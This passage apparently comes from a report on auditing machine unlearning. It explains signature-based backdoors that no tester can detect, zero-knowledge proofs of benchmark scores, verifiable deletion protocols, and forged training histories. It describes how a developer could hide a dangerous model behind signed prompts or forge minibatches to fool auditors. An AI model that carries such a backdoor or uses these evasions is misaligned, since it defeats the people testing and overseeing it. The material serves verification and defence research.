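Their black-box result applies to any model. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature and, if there is none, behaves exactly like the original. A tester who found an input on which the two models differed would have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

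Someone with the weights might notice the code that checks signatures. The white-box result therefore uses a different construction, which applies to certain algorithms that learn from randomly chosen features of the data. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester can detect the backdoor, even one who has the architecture, the weights and all the training data.

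These theorems concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They don't show that any existing language model has a backdoor, or that a developer could hide one from a tester who has the weights of a transformer, the usual design for a language model. But the signature construction would work with almost any program. A dishonest developer could put a safe language model and a dangerous one behind the same interface and send only signed prompts to the dangerous one, and no amount of black-box testing would reveal the dangerous model.

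Developers may be able to remove hidden knowledge that tests fail to detect. Lee and colleagues tested distillation into a student model with random starting weights. The student copies only the behaviour that the teacher shows on the training prompts. If no prompt includes the password or a valid signature, the student can't learn what they unlock unless the teacher's other outputs reveal it. A developer who fears a hidden trigger may therefore gain more from careful distillation than from running many more tests.

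### Proving a score without revealing the model

An outsider also needs to be sure that the developer tested the same model it deploys. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check this without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which hides them but prevents the developer from changing them later. The auditor chooses the questions only after the commitment is published. The developer then runs the model and sends the score with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce that score on those questions.

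The developer has to commit to the model before seeing the questions, because otherwise it could train the model to fail on exactly those. It could still hide a capability by training the model to fail on the whole subject before committing. The proof certifies only the score, and the auditor still has to interpret it.

Here "zero-knowledge" describes the proof, not what the model has learned. A zero-knowledge proof of a model's low score can be valid even if the model has a lot of hazardous knowledge.

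The prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights on a text of 512 tokens, and less than half a second to verify the proof. At 131 seconds per question, proofs for 1,000 questions would take about 36 hours.

A relearning test would take much longer if the developer also had to prove that it had run the attack honestly. Liang and colleagues report that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step on a fairly small image network. At that rate, an attack of 500 steps would take more than five days to prove, and an attack on a language model would take far longer. Giving the auditor supervised access to the weights would be simpler.

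### Proving that a procedure was run

An outsider can ask the developer to prove that it removed the data as promised, instead of testing the result. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, explain why simpler arrangements fail. If the developer hands over the weights and the remaining data, the outsider can't tell whether those weights came from that data. If the developer proves only that it ran the unlearning method, it may have trained the original model dishonestly. If it proves every step separately, it can still delete a record and add it back later.

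In their protocol, the developer keeps one list of training records and another of deleted ones. After each update, it publishes short fingerprints, called hashes, of both lists and of the model, and proves the following:

- It updated the model with the agreed training or unlearning algorithm.
- No deleted record is in the new training list.
- The list of deleted records has only grown.

A user who asked for a deletion also gets a proof that their record is on the deleted list and so cannot be in the training list. Eisenhofer and colleagues define security by a game that a dishonest developer wins if it proves that it deleted a record and later passes the checks with a training list containing that record. They prove that if the hash function and the proof system are secure, no efficient developer has more than a negligible chance of winning.

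Eisenhofer and colleagues' theorem holds for any agreed unlearning algorithm, including one that returns the model unchanged. They acknowledge that the parties must choose a meaningful algorithm, much as two computers must agree on a good cipher before they communicate securely. One of the algorithms they implement is amnesiac unlearning, which Brimhall and colleagues' attacker could distinguish from retraining. A developer could give a valid proof that it had run amnesiac unlearning on a model that still held much of what it was meant to forget.

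The proof of deletion also covers only one exact record. The developer labels each record with the user who sent it, so the same text from someone else counts as a different record. Text with one comma changed also counts as a different record. A proof that one record is missing therefore has very little value when a thousand papers describe the same dangerous method.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, avoid changing the list of training data. The developer commits to the full dataset once and gives each record $i$ a secret bit $b_i$, which is 1 if the record counts and 0 if it has been removed. If $g_i$ is the change that record $i$ would make to the weights, the training step uses

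$$\frac{\sum_i b_i\,g_i}{\sum_i b_i},$$

so records with a 0 have no effect. After a later request, the developer combines the old bits with the new ones and keeps a 1 only where both have a 1. If the old bits are 1101 and the new ones are 1011, the result is 1001. A record that has once received a 0 can never return. The bits stay secret, so outsiders don't learn which records the developer removed, or how many.

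The developer must retrain the model with these bits and prove each training step. The same technique can remove part of a record, such as a face in a photograph, or correct a label. It adds very little to the cost of proving the training itself, but that cost is already high:

| System | What the developer proves | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Training a linear regression on 100 records, three times through | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
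| Eisenhofer and colleagues | The same for a network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |
| Wang and colleagues | One training step of a linear regression on 50 records | 0.37 s | 0.2 s |
| Wang and colleagues | One training step of a network with four hidden neurons | 0.94 s | 0.2 s |

The two systems used different proof techniques and computers, so their proving times aren't directly comparable. Each network has a few dozen weights, while a language model has billions. Proving time also grows with the number of training steps.

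Developers may also choose weaker methods because their proofs take less time. When Eisenhofer and colleagues removed ten records from the linear regression, proving a full retraining took nearly five minutes, and proving amnesiac unlearning took 2 minutes 18 seconds. Proving a method that only trains the model to do badly on the ten records, with no guarantee of removal, took 53 seconds.

A developer could instead run the computation on a secure processor that signs its results. The outsider would then have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Eisenhofer and colleagues also note that these processors have limited memory and that attackers have found ways to extract information from them.

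### The same weights from other data

A developer can also cheat by inventing a training history. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) calls this forging. Models usually learn from small groups of records called minibatches, and each step changes the weights by the average of the changes computed from each record. Suppose that three records in a minibatch produce changes of 1, 2 and 6 to some weight, and the third record is the one to be forgotten. The average is 3. Another minibatch, without that record, produces changes of 2, 3 and 4, which also average 3. The developer can train on the first minibatch and claim to have trained on the second.

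The paper carries out a forging attack of this kind for a single forgotten record and shows that large minibatches make forging easier. It concludes that an auditor can't establish unlearning from the weights alone and must check the algorithm that produced them.

Exact matches are much harder to find than approximate ones. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) reports earlier work showing that exact forging is unrealistic on a computer that stores numbers with fixed precision. The paper also shows, for linear regression and one-layer networks, that as the verifier allows less error, the amount of data suitable for forging shrinks proportionally. Random data would therefore rarely pass a strict verifier's check, but a dishonest developer can search for data that would.

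Proofs of training don't prevent forging by themselves. A developer could train on minibatches chosen to reproduce the effect of the forgotten record, then truthfully prove that it trained on them. zkUnlearner makes this harder by choosing the minibatches with a verifiable random function, whose output looks random and comes with a proof that nobody tampered with it. With 256 records, one of them forgotten, a developer can normally choose among about $2.7\times10^{17}$ minibatches of ten. With the random function, it can use only the 26 it is given in each pass through the data.

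Random selection can't help if another record has almost the same effect as the forgotten one. Wang and colleagues therefore require the developer to prove how much each record in a minibatch differs in effect from the forgotten record, which exposes close substitutes. They leave open what to do about these substitutes, because other people may own them and object to their removal. Hazardous knowledge normally has close substitutes, even if nobody is trying to cheat.

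Forging doesn't undermine the simulator definition, because the definition compares probabilities. A forged history shows only that the retain set could have produced exactly these weights, and the weights may still reveal something about the forget set. A fair coin can land heads 100 times in a row, but anyone who saw this would have good reason to suspect a different coin. Likewise, the forger finds the right minibatches by looking at the effect of the forgotten record, and a simulator without that record would almost never select them.

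### What the developer can honestly claim

A mathematical guarantee such as certified removal would support a stronger claim than any test, because it covers every attack on the weights. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that most such guarantees require a convex loss (roughly, one with a single valley), and neural networks don't meet that condition. The few methods that don't require convexity still only guarantee removal of the influence of listed records, not of knowledge about a subject such as virology.

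A developer therefore has to word its claim according to the evidence it has. The figures here are illustrative:

| Evidence | A claim it can support |
|---|---|
| A low benchmark score | "The model answered 31% of these questions correctly when we asked them in this way." |
| A relearning test without a control | "After this fine-tuning, the model answered 32% of the held-out questions correctly, and the original answered 58%." |
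| A relearning test with several controls | "Under these attacks and budgets, our method left models at most five points above controls trained without the listed documents, at 95% confidence." |
| A test of activations | "On this measure, the model's activations resemble those for subjects it has never encountered." |
| A zero-knowledge proof of a score | "The weights we committed to in March got this score on questions that the auditor chose in April." |
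| A proof of unlearning | "We ran this algorithm on this dataset, and these exact records are no longer in the training list." |
| Training on filtered data | "We trained the model from the start without the documents that our filter flagged, and the filter missed 2% of hazardous documents in this audit." |

The relearning test with controls comes closest to the task-based definition. A developer can strengthen the test by reporting the control's catch-up budget and, where a simulator exists, publishing its code so that others can try to make the simulator fail. None of these claims justifies saying "the model no longer has the knowledge" without naming the attacks, the budget and the control.
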